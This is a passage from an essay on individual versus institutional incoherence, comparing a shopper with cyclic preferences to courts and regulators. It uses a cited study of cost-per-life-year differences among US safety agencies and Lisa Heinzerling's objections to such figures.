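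The largest difference between individual and institutional incoherence is who it harms. The shopper with cyclic preferences loses her own money, but when a court's reasons don't fit together, the people in the next lawsuit suffer. A study of 500 life-saving measures, which Sunstein and colleagues cite, found that the median cost of saving one year of life was $23,000 for measures by the US aviation regulator, $88,000 for workplace safety and several million dollars for environmental protection. It estimated that spending the same money differently could have saved 60,000 more lives a year. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objects that such figures rest on debatable choices, such as how much less to count lives saved in the future, and that people may reasonably spend more to prevent risks they can't avoid. The second point could justify some of the differences in spending. But if an agency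 has no such reason, the people it fails to save have a stronger complaint about its incoherence than the shopper has about her own.
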